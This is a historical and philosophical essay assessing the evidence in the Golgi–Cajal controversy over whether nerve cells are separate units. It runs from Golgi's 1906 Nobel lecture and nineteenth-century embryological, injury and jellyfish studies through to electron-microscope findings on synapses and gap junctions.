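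These were good reasons to doubt that the work of the brain could be divided up cell by cell, and physiologists had not established claim 5 by 1906. But Golgi was wrong to treat group action as an alternative to separate cells. Cajal had his own theory of group action, in which every cell was separate. As Jones describes it, Cajal thought that a group of fibres entering the cerebral cortex excites a larger group of pyramidal cells, the main output cells of the cortex. The collaterals of those cells then spread the excitation further, in an "avalanche of conduction". Cajal had published his first proposals about these circuits in 1892 and 1894.

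Nansen, for example, doubted claim 5 but accepted claim 2. Golgi cited him in the lecture for the view that the network of fine fibrils, not the cells, is the real organ of nervous activity. But Nansen had also denied that nerve cells fuse.

Cajal replied in Stockholm that a continuous network would be very convenient, but that nature "seems unaware of our intellectual need for convenience and unity". Distillations' *A Cold Day in Stockholm* (2023), a magazine article about the rivalry, treats this as a parting shot. It is also a fair reply to anyone who infers that the brain's cells must be joined because the brain works as a unified whole.

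Mazzarello and D'Angelo (2010), in *Discovery and rediscoveries of Golgi cells*, use the Golgi cell, a large cell in the cerebellum, to defend Golgi's intuition that nerve cells act in groups. They write that Golgi expected this cell to produce complex effects across a whole network, and that researchers have finally demonstrated this. The finding supports Golgi's interest in group action but not the idea that nerve cells are fused together, because a separate cell can have such effects.

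Only one of Golgi's objections would give his alternative any support:

| Objection | Claim it attacks | Does it show the claim unproved in 1906? | Does it support the diffuse network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that are separate in the embryo may join later | The step from 3 to 2 | Yes | No |
| Axons lose their identity in the network | 1 and 2 | Only if the network exists | Yes |
| Waller's law says nothing about single cells | 4 | In part, though the law remains some evidence | No |
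| The law of conduction has no direct test and needs special exceptions | 6 | Yes, as a general law | No |
| Nerve cells act in groups | 5 | Yes | No, since separate cells can act in groups |

### What Golgi saw

In his lecture, Golgi asked what "proven anatomical facts" supported the claims of Bethe and others about a net on the surface of nerve cells, and the same question applies to his own network.

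Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 surviving slides from Golgi's laboratory. They could follow axons only a short distance from the cell body, although they saw some divide. In the white matter of the cerebellum, bundles of axons ran into a meshwork of fibres that crossed in different directions. They suggest that Golgi lost track of single fibres in places like this, where fibres at different depths overlap. Thick slices would have made this worse, and the two they could measure were about twice as thick as Cajal's.

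The slides are imperfect evidence of what Golgi could see when he formed his theory. Most of his preparations are lost, and of the six surviving slides he signed, five are dated 1899 and only one is from 1877. The researchers also avoided their strongest lenses for fear of damaging the slides, so Golgi may have been able to follow axons further than they could.

But Golgi's own words suggest the same problem. The first plate of his 1885 monograph shows cells from the human cerebral cortex. In its legend, he wrote that the axon became too thin to follow further and described it as "destined to get lost in the diffuse net". He inferred that it entered a network, but an axon that ended on another cell or passed out of the slice could disappear from view in the same way.

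Golgi reasoned similarly about the spinal cord. He could trace a motor fibre back to a single cell, but a sensory fibre divided into finer and finer threads until he lost it. He concluded that sensory fibres reach cells only indirectly, through the network. Cajal and Kölliker later followed collaterals of these sensory fibres to the motor cells, so at least some of the threads had destinations that Golgi had not found.

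### What he drew

*The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi* (Mazzarello and Raviola, 2011) compares Golgi's early and late drawings. In the papers Golgi published between 1873 and 1885, the branching axons of the cerebellar cortex and the olfactory bulb (the first part of the brain to receive signals about smell) are independent of one another. In the drawings for the 1906 lecture, a network of branching and fusing fibres fills the whole granular layer of the cerebellum, which lies beneath the Purkinje cells. The article concludes that Golgi first drew the cells of the cerebellum as separate units and merged their axons only later, when he was defending the reticular theory.

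This is the most damaging evidence against the network. Golgi told his audience in Stockholm that the network was an anatomical fact he had recognized years before the neuron theory appeared. If he had, the drawings he made at the time should show it. The 1885 figure legend shows that he already believed in the network then, so he did not invent it for the lecture, but he only began to draw it later.

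A more innocent explanation is that Golgi's drawings were composites. In a letter of 1927 that De Carlos and Borrell reproduce, Cajal described combining cells from several slices in a single drawing, a trick he said Golgi, van Gehuchten and Retzius had also used. A composite contains more axons than any one slice, and enough of them crowded together could look like a network. But Golgi described one of his 1906 drawings of the cerebellum as an exact reproduction from life, so this explanation is hard to apply to that drawing.

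### What he inferred from function

Golgi said he attached great importance to the network because the way it was composed "clearly indicated its significance". He believed that every nerve cell in the brain and spinal cord contributed to it, so it seemed to him to be the organ that connected them all.

The historian Guido Cimino explains in the magazine Mètode that this seemed natural because most anatomists in the 1870s assumed that the nervous system was a continuous network. The assumption fit the French physiologist Pierre Flourens's influential doctrine that the cerebral cortex works as a whole. Golgi also began by assuming a network, and his first preparations with the black reaction seemed to confirm it. They also seemed to show a new kind of network, made of axons rather than dendrites, which he could be proud of discovering. According to Cimino, the idea then became a "postulate"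 that shaped what Golgi saw afterwards.

Cimino's account makes the mistake understandable, but it also means Golgi's later observations did not independently support the network. Golgi had also weakened the functional argument himself by granting, like Forel, that a signal can pass without continuity. If contact is enough, the fact that brain regions work together is no evidence that their fibres fuse.

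*From images to physiology* (Mazzarello, 2018) treats both men in this way. Cajal already had the idea of independent nerve cells in mind when he took up the black reaction, and the article calls the controversy a dramatic case of "theory-driven perception of the same morphological evidence". There is much truth in this, but the evidence was not quite the same, because Cajal had better preparations of the ends of axons. His picture of those endings also survived more checks than Golgi's, since other anatomists looked for the endings he described and found them.

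### Was Golgi stubborn?

Cajal accused Golgi of ignoring recent work, of "deliberate omissions" and of not correcting any of his old errors. Distillations repeats a strong version of the charge, calling Golgi a "prisoner" of his idea, "against all evidence that emerged in the years to come".

The lecture doesn't support the charge in this form. Golgi discussed Apáthy, Bethe, Donaggio, Nissl, Holmgren and several others who had published in the previous ten years or so. He said Cajal's reduced silver stain had produced the finest and most important results on the inner structure of the nerve cell.

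Golgi also continued to study nerve cells after the 1880s. He returned to nervous tissue after his work on malaria, and in 1898 he reported the structure inside cells now called the Golgi apparatus. Bentivoglio and colleagues even found slides from his laboratory labelled with Cajal's name. Someone there had probably prepared them with Cajal's stain in the early twentieth century.

Distillations credits that stain with the "final nail in the coffin" of the reticular theory, because it showed that neurofibrils stay inside the cell. But Golgi's network did not depend on the fibrils, so he could accept everything Cajal showed with this stain and still believe in the network.

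Golgi can still be criticised, more narrowly, for hardly mentioning the evidence that bore most directly on the network. By 1906, several anatomists had used his own stain to confirm much of what Cajal reported about where axons go. Golgi answered Cajal on only one case, the baskets around the Purkinje cells, and did not explain why others had seen the fibres end there.

Saceleanu, Covache-Busuioc and colleagues (2022) defend Golgi in *An Important Step in Neuroscience*, arguing that the reticular theory is relevant again because glial cells called astrocytes form a connected network. They suggest that Golgi supported the theory so fiercely because the regions he drew contain many glial cells. But Golgi said that the network consisted exclusively of nervous filaments, which came from axons, so the discovery of a glial network does not show that he was right.

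Cimino's defence is better. He argues that around 1900 neither side had decisive facts, and that Golgi's sharp criticism helped the neuronists to develop their theory. The facts were indeed not decisive for claim 2 in its strict form, so Golgi's refusal to accept the doctrine was reasonable. The lack of decisive facts does less to justify his confidence in the network. Golgi joked that he suffered from "hypothesisphobia", and he treated spines, neurofibrils and the chain theory with great caution, but he did not apply the same caution to the network, which he regarded as his own discovery.

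Two people with a microscope might have settled, or at least narrowed, the disagreement about the baskets. In 1889, Cajal wrote to Golgi that his preparations were so clear that it was absurd to doubt certain facts, and that he hoped to visit Pavia on his way home from Berlin. Golgi sent him a paper on malaria. Cajal went to Pavia anyway, but Golgi was away, and they first met in Stockholm, when they collected the prize.

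## What did evidence beyond stained adult tissue add?

If the black reaction always stopped where two cells fuse, Cajal's slides could not show that nerve cells are separate. But slices of adult brain were never the only evidence. By 1891, His had followed nerve fibres in embryos, Forel had traced how far damage spreads after an injury, and Schäfer and Nansen had examined the nerves of sea creatures. Sherrington later added arguments from reflexes, and in 1907 the American embryologist Ross Harrison reported that he had watched living nerve fibres grow. This evidence is the best reply to anyone who thinks anatomists accepted the doctrine too early. It supports claim 1 (one anatomical unit), claim 3 (one embryonic cell) and claim 4 (unit of nutrition) very well, but claim 2 (contact without fusion) much less well.

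### Fibres that grow out of single cells

Wilhelm His worked on human embryos that he stained with haematoxylin, so his results did not depend on silver. According to Bock, His reported in October 1886 that the early nervous system is a mass of independent cells. His main finding, as Sotelo (2020) summarises it in *The History of the Synapse*, was that every nerve fibre begins as the outgrowth of a single cell. This directly supports claim 3 and, in the embryo, claim 1.

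Wilhelm His had to infer growth from a series of dead embryos of different ages, and other anatomists interpreted similar series differently. According to one rival view, usually credited to the German physiologist Victor Hensen, embryonic cells stay joined by bridges of living substance, which lengthen into nerve fibres as the cells move apart. According to another, the chain theory, a row of cells builds each fibre. Ross Harrison complained in *Further experiments on the development of peripheral nerves* (1906) of "the futility of trying by this method to satisfy everyone". He thought only experiments could settle the matter.

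Harrison described his own experiment in *Observations on the living developing nerve fiber*, a four-page report of 1907. He took frog embryos about 3 millimetres long, before any nerve fibres were visible, and cut out pieces of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. He put each piece in a drop of lymph from an adult frog. The lymph clotted and held the tissue still, and he sealed the preparation over a hollow slide. Most pieces lived for about a week, and a few lived for nearly four weeks.

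Fibres grew out of the tissue into the clot. Each had a swollen tip with fine filaments that changed shape so fast that Harrison found them hard to draw. One fibre lengthened by almost 0.02 millimetres in 25 minutes, and the longest reached 0.2 millimetres. Pieces of future muscle, yolk and belly skin produced no such fibres. He could see fibres arise from individual cells in several cultures of tissue from the gill region.

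The clot contained no row of cells that could fuse into a fibre and no existing bridge that could stretch into one, so neither rival theory could explain these fibres. A critic could still object that tissue in a drop of lymph does not grow normally, but Harrison had a good answer. In other embryos he replaced a stretch of spinal cord with a cylinder of clotted blood or lymph, and within two to four days fibres without any sheath cells had grown into it. He also found the same swollen tips in sections of normal embryos. His evidence was weaker in one respect, because he found most of his fibres when they had almost finished growing and so watched only some of them grow.

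Harrison (1910) gave the full account in *The outgrowth of the nerve fibre as a mode of protoplasmic movement*. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría (2015), in *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence on the study*, quote his distinction between the cell first extending a filament and neurofibrils then forming inside it. If he was right, a single cell produces the fibrils in a growing fibre, and they are not independent paths that cells grow around, though they might still cross into another cell later.

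The living tips also matched the growth cones that Cajal had described in silver-stained chick embryos in 1890. This meant that at least some of the ends seen with the black reaction were real. But it did not test what the stain does where one nerve cell might join another, because Harrison's fibres ended in a clot, where they had no other nerve cell to fuse with. He left the question of how a fibre makes contact with its target to later work.

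### Damage that stays within one cell

Forel had learned his method from Bernhard von Gudden in Munich. He cut a bundle of nerve fibres, waited, and looked for the parts of the brain that wasted away. Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría mention the motor cells of the cranial nerves, which shrank after he cut the nerves' roots. Forel found damage in the cell body itself, whereas Waller's law concerned the part of the fibre beyond the cut. According to Bock, Forel's results of January 1887 showed that the damage was sharply limited to the cells whose fibres he had cut, and that the cells next to them were unharmed.

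This is good evidence for claims 1 and 4, because the cell body and a fibre that may end far away behave as a unit when either is injured. It also has some bearing on claim 2, where it has an advantage over embryology because the cells had already made their connections when Forel cut them. As with Waller's dying fibres, fused neighbours might have kept the injured cell alive or been damaged along with it, but neither seems to have happened.

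The inference isn't conclusive, though. A skeletal muscle fibre is a single mass formed from many fused cells, yet part of it can die while the rest survives, so damage can stop without a cell boundary. Neurologists later found that damage can also cross a cell boundary, because some nerve cells shrink when they lose their usual input, even though they aren't joined to the cells that died. Sotelo describes Forel's atrophy as confined to particular circuits, which is a looser claim than Bock's, since a circuit contains more than one cell. A reticularist could fairly say that a bridge between two cells might be wide enough to carry a signal but too narrow to keep damaged tissue alive.

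### A jellyfish that should have had a network

The case for a network relied heavily on the belief that signals needed one. Nerves were known to work by electricity, and Sotelo suggests that anatomists could not see how electricity would jump from one independent cell to the next. Forel called the reticular theory a "physiological postulate". Under the microscope, the jellyfish turned out not to have such a network, though it had seemed the perfect example.

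French's *Some Concepts of Nerve Structure and Function in Britain, 1875-1885* describes how the physiologist George Romanes investigated whether jellyfish have nerves. When he cut off the rim of a jellyfish's bell, the bell stopped beating but still contracted if he pinched it. He then cut the bell into strips with overlapping slits from both sides, and waves of contraction still passed through. The waves stopped only when a strip was very narrow, and then abruptly at one point. Romanes concluded that the bell must contain a dense web of nervous paths joined to one another.

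In the summer of 1877 Romanes asked his friend Schäfer to look for the web of nerve fibres. He told Darwin that Schäfer "can see ghosts of things where other people can't". Schäfer stained the jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* with gold chloride and found the web, but each fibre was separate, and some ended freely after 3 or 4 millimetres. The fibres often ran close beside one another, and Schäfer suggested that a signal passed between them by induction, "whether electrical or of some other kind".

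Schäfer had reason to expect joined fibres and admitted that his result seemed almost incredible, so it is unlikely that he saw only what he was looking for. The Royal Society also had trouble believing it. In the *Referee's report by Edwin Ray Lankester*, dated January 1878, the zoologist found the conclusions "too dubious" for the society's main journal. French quotes his reason, which was that the fibres were probably not nerves because they ended without joining anything. Lankester was using the reticular view to dismiss evidence against it. In the *Referee's report by Allen Thomson*, an older biologist saw no reason to doubt the observations, though he advised Schäfer to speculate less. Thomson had looked at some of the specimens himself and seen fibres that ended suddenly and others that faded into the surrounding tissue.

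The society asked Schäfer to withdraw the paper but changed its mind when the brothers Oskar and Richard Hertwig published their own study of jellyfish nerves. The Hertwigs had not described separate fibres, so the society's change of mind was not a judgement on whether the fibres were separate. Romanes doubted the separate fibres at first but had accepted them by 1885. He then suggested that signals in the spinal cord might also pass between fibres that do not join.

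Schäfer's finding supports claim 2 only in jellyfish, and only as far as his microscope could show. Gold chloride was also one of the stains in which Gerlach had seen a network, so the stain could hardly settle the general question. But the finding did remove an important argument for joined fibres, which Romanes had inferred, apparently wrongly, from the way jellyfish behaved. The leech offered a similar hint. Armauer Hansen recorded in 1881 that its motor nerves reach the muscles through triangular thickenings and do not rejoin. If a nerve could act on something it was not continuous with, brains did not need a network to work.

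Few people drew this conclusion at the time. The jellyfish work was available by 1891, but French thinks that even Cajal never learned of it, so it can't explain why anatomists accepted the doctrine.

### What Nansen did and did not deny

Nansen's monograph, published in 1887 in the yearbook of the Bergens Museum, covers lobsters, worms, limpets, sea squirts and the hagfish. Much of it concerns the "dotted substance", the tangle of fine fibres in the middle of an invertebrate's nerve centres. Nansen argued that the net other anatomists saw there was an illusion, because the fibres are tubes and a slice across a bundle of tubes looks like a mesh. In sea squirts he also soaked the tissue until it came apart, and he saw no fusions between the isolated fibres.

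He had two arguments against direct connections between the cells. First, the connections he thought he had found disappeared under his strongest lenses, except for a few short bridges that he took for the remains of cell division. Second, many of a lobster's nerve cells have only one outgrowth, the axon, so they have no dendrites to join them to their neighbours. The second argument doesn't depend on fine microscopy, but it counts only against networks of dendrites, such as Gerlach's.

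Historians who list Nansen among the founders of the doctrine tend to leave out his other views. He supposed that if nerve cells were connected at all, it was through the branches of their axons. He asked what could prevent those branches from communicating, though he admitted that he had never seen them do so. He also believed that some nerve fibres form in the dotted substance, where many slender tubes unite into thicker ones, rather than coming from any one cell. Such a fibre would contradict claim 1. Like Golgi, he thought that dendrites feed the cell.

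Nansen's evidence depended partly on Golgi's stain. *Fridtjof Nansen and the Neuron* (Bock and Helle, 2016) describes how he adapted the stain to the high salt concentrations that tissue from sea animals needs. It worked in the lobster but failed completely in the ragworm *Nereis*, where he had to rely on ordinary stains.

When Nansen defended his doctoral work in April 1888, his first opponent, Axel Holst, told him that the data were too weak for such revolutionary conclusions and complained that there were no slides to inspect. Nansen replied that the slides did not last a month, and that no scientist could put forward a hypothesis with complete certainty. Both men had a point, since Nansen had good evidence that direct fusions were not the usual arrangement in the animals he examined. He had much less evidence about where the finest branches of an axon go in a mammal, which Golgi and Cajal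 would soon dispute.

### Signals that pass one way

Sherrington argued for a junction between neurons without needing to see it, by comparing conduction along a nerve with conduction through a reflex. In a reflex, a signal enters the spinal cord by a sensory fibre and leaves by a motor fibre. If an experimenter stimulates a nerve fibre halfway along, the signal travels in both directions. But stimulating the spinal-cord end of a cut motor root sends no signal out along the sensory root. Reflexes are also slower than conduction over the same length of nerve, tire more easily, and may need several weak stimuli in succession to set them off. Something in the spinal cord must therefore behave differently from a nerve fibre, and Sherrington argued that a surface between one neuron and the next would explain the difference.

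He also noticed that as a stimulus gets stronger, a reflex spreads to more muscles in jumps rather than gradually. One would expect this if signals have to pass from unit to unit, though a network with a few narrow passages might behave the same way.

One of Sherrington's comparisons had a faulty premise. French explains that when Sherrington wrote his book in 1904, he believed Apáthy and Bethe had shown that the jellyfish's nerves were continuous, contrary to Schäfer. Romanes had found that waves of contraction can run either way along a strip of the bell, so Sherrington could contrast a continuous system that conducts both ways with the mammalian spinal cord, which conducts one way and presumably has valves. In 1935 he accepted that Schäfer had been right. On that view, separate fibres can conduct both ways too, so the contrast is no longer evidence about continuity. His comparison between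 a reflex and a single nerve fibre is unaffected.

Even that comparison shows only that there is a valve, not what it is made of. Romanes's strips were still in one piece when they became too narrow to pass a wave, so continuous tissue can block a signal, and a fused bridge that was wider at one end might conduct better in one direction. A boundary between two cells was the simpler explanation, which is probably why Sherrington called it likely and claimed no more than that.

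### The evidence by date and by claim

The table rates how strongly each line of evidence supported each claim. A dash means that it had little or no bearing.

| Evidence | Available | 1. One anatomical unit | 2. Contact without fusion | 3. One embryonic cell | 4. Unit of nutrition | 5. Unit of function | 6. Dynamic polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer, jellyfish (1877) | By 1891 | Some | Some, in jellyfish | — | — | — | — |
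| His, human embryos (1886) | By 1891 | Some, in the embryo | — | Some | — | — | — |
| Forel, cut nerves (1887) | By 1891 | Strong | Weak | — | Strong | — | — |
| Nansen, marine animals (1887) | By 1891 | Mixed | Some, mainly in invertebrates | — | — | — | — |
| Sherrington, reflexes (1897–1906) | By 1906 | — | Weak | — | — | Weak | Some |
| Harrison, living fibres (1907, 1910) | Later | Strong, in the embryo | — | Strong | — | — | — |

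Claim 1 gained the most support, from embryos, injuries and eventually living tissue. Apart from stained embryos, only His's work supported claim 3 in 1891, which helps to explain why the chain theory could do so much damage around 1900. Harrison's proof came too late to justify accepting the claim in the 1890s. Golgi and Cajal disagreed mainly about claim 2 in mammals. By 1891, the only real evidence for it beyond stained slides was Forel's work, which was indirect.

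### Does the agreement rule out a network?

Neuronists could reasonably argue that so many different methods would not all be wrong in the same direction. A quirk of silver chromate would not explain why a cell body shrinks after its fibre is cut, and a fine bridge that His had missed in a dead embryo would not explain why fibres grow into a clot. This is a strong argument against a network that exists from the beginning, because supporters of such a network would need a separate explanation for each result.

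The embryological evidence is weaker against a network that forms late. Golgi suggested that nerve cells might grow separately and fuse only when they reach their targets. That assumption alone would explain all of this evidence, because His and Harrison would have seen the same things if it were true.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose an anatomist starts with three equally likely possibilities: nerve cells are always separate, they are joined from the start, or they fuse late. His's result has a probability of 0.9 if the cells begin separate and 0.2 if they begin joined. For Harrison's result, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Forel's result has a probability of 0.9 if the cells are always separate, 0.3 if they are joined from the start, and 0.5 if they fuse late, since late bridges might be narrow. Assuming that the methods fail independently, the anatomist multiplies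 the three probabilities for each possibility, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

| Possibility | At the start | After His and Forel | After Harrison as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always separate | 33% | 61% | 64% |
| Joined from the start | 33% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Fused late | 33% | 34% | 36% |

Harrison's experiment nearly rules out the original network but does not help distinguish permanent separation from late fusion. Permanent separation is 1.8 times as likely as late fusion both before and after the experiment, and more cultures would not change that ratio.

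Other observations are hard to reconcile with late fusion. The damage Forel observed stopped at the injured cell even though the connections had already formed. Schäfer's jellyfish, if he saw them correctly, had working nervous systems with separate fibres. The young animals in which Cajal traced free endings could often already breathe and move. If their nerve cells had not fused yet, signals must have been crossing between separate cells before the fusion that was supposed to let them through. A reticularist could answer that the parts of the brain Cajal stained were not yet in use, or that the fusions were there and the stain had missed them.

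A network that formed late could fit this evidence only if the bridges between its cells were narrow enough to keep damage from spreading, conducted in one direction and were not needed for signals to pass in young animals. These were a lot of assumptions, so such a network was unlikely. But Held's version required only very fine links between the tip of an axon and the cell beneath it, and studies of embryos, cut nerves and reflexes could not rule them out.

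## Did electron microscopy vindicate Cajal's side?

Electron microscopy vindicated Cajal's side on the main question, because it showed a boundary between nerve cells where Held had drawn fine links. It also showed that Held and another reticularist, Leopold Auerbach, had drawn axon endings more accurately than the neuronists who dismissed their drawings as artefacts.

### Two membranes, 20 nanometres apart

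Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light, so an electron microscope can easily resolve a gap of 20 nanometres. In the early 1950s the hard part was preparing brain tissue well enough to look at. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of the American anatomist Sanford Palay (2024), researchers had learned to do this by embedding tissue in a plastic, butyl methacrylate, and cutting it into very thin sections with knives of broken plate glass. Palay went to the Rockefeller Institute for six months to learn these methods from George Palade.

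Palay's own contribution was to preserve the nerve cells properly. Osmic acid preserves cells but soaks into tissue poorly, so he injected it into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the rat's brain. The motor cells of the abducens nucleus, which control an eye muscle, lie close to the surface there.

In *The fine structure of neurons*, Palay and Palade (1955) wrote mainly about the inside of the cell and did not mention synapses in any of the four points of their abstract. But one of their pictures showed the end of an axon on a motor cell more clearly than anyone had seen before. Each cell had its own membrane, and a gap of about 20 nanometres separated the two. The axon ending contained mitochondria and many tiny vesicles. A year later, Palay described the junction as "a discontinuity between the cytoplasms of the pre- and postsynaptic elements".

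Osmium darkens the membranes of all the cells in a section, so Palay could see both sides of the junction at once, whereas Cajal had usually seen only one.

Electron micrographs of frog synapses, also published in 1955, counted against the neurofibril theories. Fine filaments ran through the axon ending towards the junction but stopped short of it, whereas the theories of Held and Bethe required them to continue into the next cell.

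The gap also appears when cells are frozen quickly and imaged while still frozen, which avoids most of the conventional process of killing tissue, drying it and setting it in plastic. This suggests that the gap is not an artefact of that process. *Neuronal synaptic architecture revealed by cryo-correlative light and electron microscopy* (2025) reports on 18 synapses prepared by freezing, in which the gap was smooth-edged, fairly uniform and still about 20 nanometres wide. However, the dense layer that conventional micrographs show just inside the receiving cell's membrane did not appear. It may have been too faint to see in frozen tissue, but preparation evidently affects what electron microscopists see too.

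A more serious limitation in 1955 was that the best picture showed one kind of junction in one part of the rat's brain. Nobody had a clear view of synapses in the cerebral cortex until 1959, when George Gray of University College London found them on dendritic spines, dendrite stems and cell bodies. Until then, anatomists had disagreed about whether the spines received signals, were artefacts or were the tips of axons stuck to the dendrite. Gray's colleague Donald Sholl had puzzled over where the cortical synapses were, but the old Golgi slides he was using had no cover slips, so he could not use oil-immersion lenses on them. Anatomists had therefore believed for almost seventy years after Waldeyer's review that cortical cells meet by contact, without knowing for certain where most of the contacts were.

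Gray's results supported Cajal on the spines. They may also have supported him on a smaller point, his 1906 suggestion that a cement might hold the cells' surfaces together. Where the tissue had torn, the thickened patch of the receiving cell's membrane had stayed attached to the axon ending.

### The endings that the silver stains missed

In 1956 Ralph Wyckoff and John Z. Young published electron micrographs of motor cells in the spinal cord. Their pictures were poorer than Palay and Palade's but showed more of the cell surface, which was densely covered with axon endings.

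This was surprising because the endings were generally thought to be scattered. Cajal had drawn small knobs dotted over the motor cells, and E. C. Hoff had found much the same at Oxford in 1932. Both used reduced silver stains, which Cajal had introduced in 1903. Held in 1897 and Auerbach in 1898 had instead drawn motor cells densely covered with endings. Neuronists, including Young, had thought this dense covering was an artefact of tissue processing.

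Young's own micrographs now matched the reticularists' drawings. Keith Richardson, the histologist in Young's department, then developed a light-microscope preparation similar to Auerbach's, which showed the same dense covering. So the endings could have been seen with a light microscope all along, but the neuronists' preferred stains had not shown them.

Gray and Ray Guillery found out why in 1961 by comparing silver-stained spinal cord under the light microscope with the same kind of tissue under the electron microscope. The silver coloured only a ring of fine filaments inside the ending. Only some endings in the spinal cord contain such a ring, so the rest stayed invisible. In the cerebral cortex, Gray and Guillery found no endings with rings, which explains why reduced silver shows almost no synapses there.

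The ring also lies some way back from the membrane, so on a slide a fairly wide clear space separated the silver from the next cell. Most of that space was the unstained front part of the axon ending. An anatomist could have mistaken it for the gap between two nerve cells, although he would have been right that the cells were separate.

Held and Auerbach had the opposite problem, because they could not have seen a gap of 20 nanometres between an ending and the cell beneath it. They described the endings well but then inferred that the endings were continuous with the cells, although their microscopes could not show whether the two were joined or separate.

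| Question | Cajal's side | Reticularists | Electron micrographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a boundary separate an axon ending from the next cell? | Yes | No, according to Held | Yes, two membranes with a gap |
| How densely do endings cover a motor cell? | Sparsely | Densely, according to Held and Auerbach | Densely |
| Do fibrils cross from one cell to the next? | No | Yes, according to Held and Bethe | No crossing seen in the frog |
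| Are dendritic spines real? | Yes, according to Cajal | Golgi doubted it | Yes, and they receive signals |

Guillery later remarked that most people ignored the confirmation of Held's and Auerbach's drawings. By the 1950s the doctrine was widely accepted and had become a useful way of analysing the brain, so few neuroscientists had reason to revisit the losing side's observations.

These findings weaken some of Cajal's later claims, but not the case he made around 1890, which rested on the black reaction rather than reduced silver. In Stockholm he argued that his opponents' methods showed "far less" than his own, but they showed more endings on a motor cell than his did.

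### The baskets that Golgi and Cajal argued about

Electron microscopists also examined the baskets around the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, where Cajal thought axons ended and Golgi thought they only passed by. Palay returned to the cerebellum with Victoria Chan-Palay, and they published a book on it in 1974. Constantino Sotelo, a neuroanatomist who has studied the cerebellum since the 1960s, writes in *Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramon y Cajal* (2010) that the book confirmed almost all of Cajal's circuit.

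But the lower part of the basket is a brush of fine branches around the start of the Purkinje cell's axon, and Sotelo and Rodolfo Llinás reported in 1972 that glial cells almost completely separate the two. Later researchers counted no more than two synapses in each brush. Sotelo thinks the brush works mainly by producing an electric field that makes the Purkinje cell less likely to fire. Cajal was right that the branches end there without fusing, but he did not know what they do, partly because he never considered that one nerve cell might inhibit another.

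### Exceptions to the doctrine

Palay had photographed the gap between neurons. In 1967 he and Sotelo also gave the first description of electrical synapses in the mammalian brain, in a region of the rat's brainstem that handles balance. At these synapses, ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell into the other through gap junctions. Each cell keeps its own membrane, so the cells aren't fused as reticularists described, but these synapses don't quite fit claim 2 (contact without fusion) either.

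In 2023 biologists reconstructed part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly, a transparent sea animal, in three dimensions from electron micrographs. They found fused nerve cells, whose branches join with no membrane between them. If they are right, claim 2 doesn't hold for all animals, as Cajal tended to say it did. It could still hold for vertebrates, which is all that Sherrington had thought likely.

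The claims about function have held up less well. Claim 6 (signals enter by the dendrites and leave by the axon) has many exceptions. *The Gliocentric Brain* (2018) lists synapses between two axons, two dendrites and two cell bodies, and between most of the possible pairings of different parts. Some nerve cells also release their signals without forming a synapse. Sotelo and a colleague found that fewer than 9% of the swellings along serotonin-releasing fibres in part of the rat's cerebellum formed a synapse. The serotonin from the rest spreads through the surrounding fluid and affects any cell that has the right receptors. Sotelo compares this to a radio broadcast rather than a telephone call.

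Not every proposed exception contradicts the doctrine. *The Gliocentric Brain* calls synapses between axons and glial cells an "obvious contradiction" of it, and they do contradict that review's version, in which the neuron is the elemental unit of all cognitive functions. But none of the six claims rules out signals from nerve cells to other kinds of cell.

### Do the exceptions overturn the doctrine?

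R. Douglas Fields, who wrote the 2005 *Science* article with Bullock and others, argued a year later in *Beyond the Neuron Doctrine*, published in *Scientific American*, that both sides were right. He pointed to gap junctions and concluded that "Golgi was right" because neurons can be networked together. He also described Daniel Johnston's recordings from the rat hippocampus, in which some impulses travelled backwards from the cell body into the dendrites and others began in the dendrites. A 2023 paper in *Brain Structure and Function* is a more recent example of this conciliatory view.

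The case against claim 6 as a universal law is convincing, but the case for Golgi is not. His network excluded dendrites, and many of the gap junctions found since join dendrites. Fields also says Golgi argued that his own stain produced an artefact when it showed nerve cells as separate. That would have been a good objection, but Golgi did not make it in his Nobel lecture.

Even Bullock and colleagues, who want neuroscientists to look beyond the doctrine, accept that part of it has held up. They object that it leaves out important aspects of how neurons work. This is compatible with much of what Sotelo defends, although his tone is very different. He thinks most of Cajal's principles are stronger now than in 1906. His teacher, Fernando de Castro, was Cajal's last pupil. At a meeting in Hungary in 1977, the anatomist János Szentágothai teased Sotelo about this, asking how a disciple of de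 Castro could defend gap junctions when they proved the reticularists right.

Sotelo replies with three arguments that cells joined by gap junctions are still separate cells:

- **Development.** The joined cells come from different embryonic cells, and they form their gap junctions late. In one part of the rat's brainstem, these appear between about the tenth and fifteenth days after birth, when most chemical synapses already exist.
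- **Structure.** The channels open and close in response to chemical signals, and they occur only between particular kinds of cell. A fused mass of tissue would have no such control over what passes where.
- **Nutrition.** When Sotelo cut the nerve of balance in frogs, the axon endings that had gap junctions survived much longer than endings without them. But they too eventually died, within about two months.

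The second argument is the best of the three. It shows that the joined cells can regulate their connection, which is a good reason to keep counting them as two. The first argument rules out the possibility that the cells failed to separate when they divided, but not the one Golgi had raised, that cells grow separately and join afterwards.

The frog experiment weakens an argument the neuronists made in the 1890s. They took the death of a cut fibre as evidence that it was not joined to the cells at its far end, because those cells would have kept it alive. But the endings Sotelo studied died even though they were joined to living cells by channels that let nutrients through. The death of a cut fibre is still good evidence that the fibre depends on its own cell body (claim 4), but it is weaker evidence than it seemed that the fibre is not connected to the next cell. A wider connection might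 have kept the fibre alive, so the argument still has some force against large fusions.

Sotelo is less consistent about dynamic polarization. In his abstract he says that the law does not fit some of the new findings, yet he ends by saying that it "still prevails". The first statement is easier to defend, because the law describes most synapses in the cerebellum but Cajal claimed more than that.

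The disagreement is partly about what it takes to overturn a doctrine. Someone who treats the six claims as universal laws has to give up claim 6 and qualify claims 2 and 5. But claims 1 to 4 have held up well as a description of how most vertebrate nerve cells are built and connected. Guillery took roughly this middle position when he recommended keeping the doctrine as a practical tool.

### Why later confirmation does not settle the matter

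In the usual account, the micrographs showed that Cajal had been right all along. *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy* (2022), a recent example, describes communication through synapses as a "striking assumption" of Cajal's, for which electron microscopy provided key structural evidence. If it was an assumption, this evidence shows that it was a good one, but not that Cajal had adequate grounds for it.

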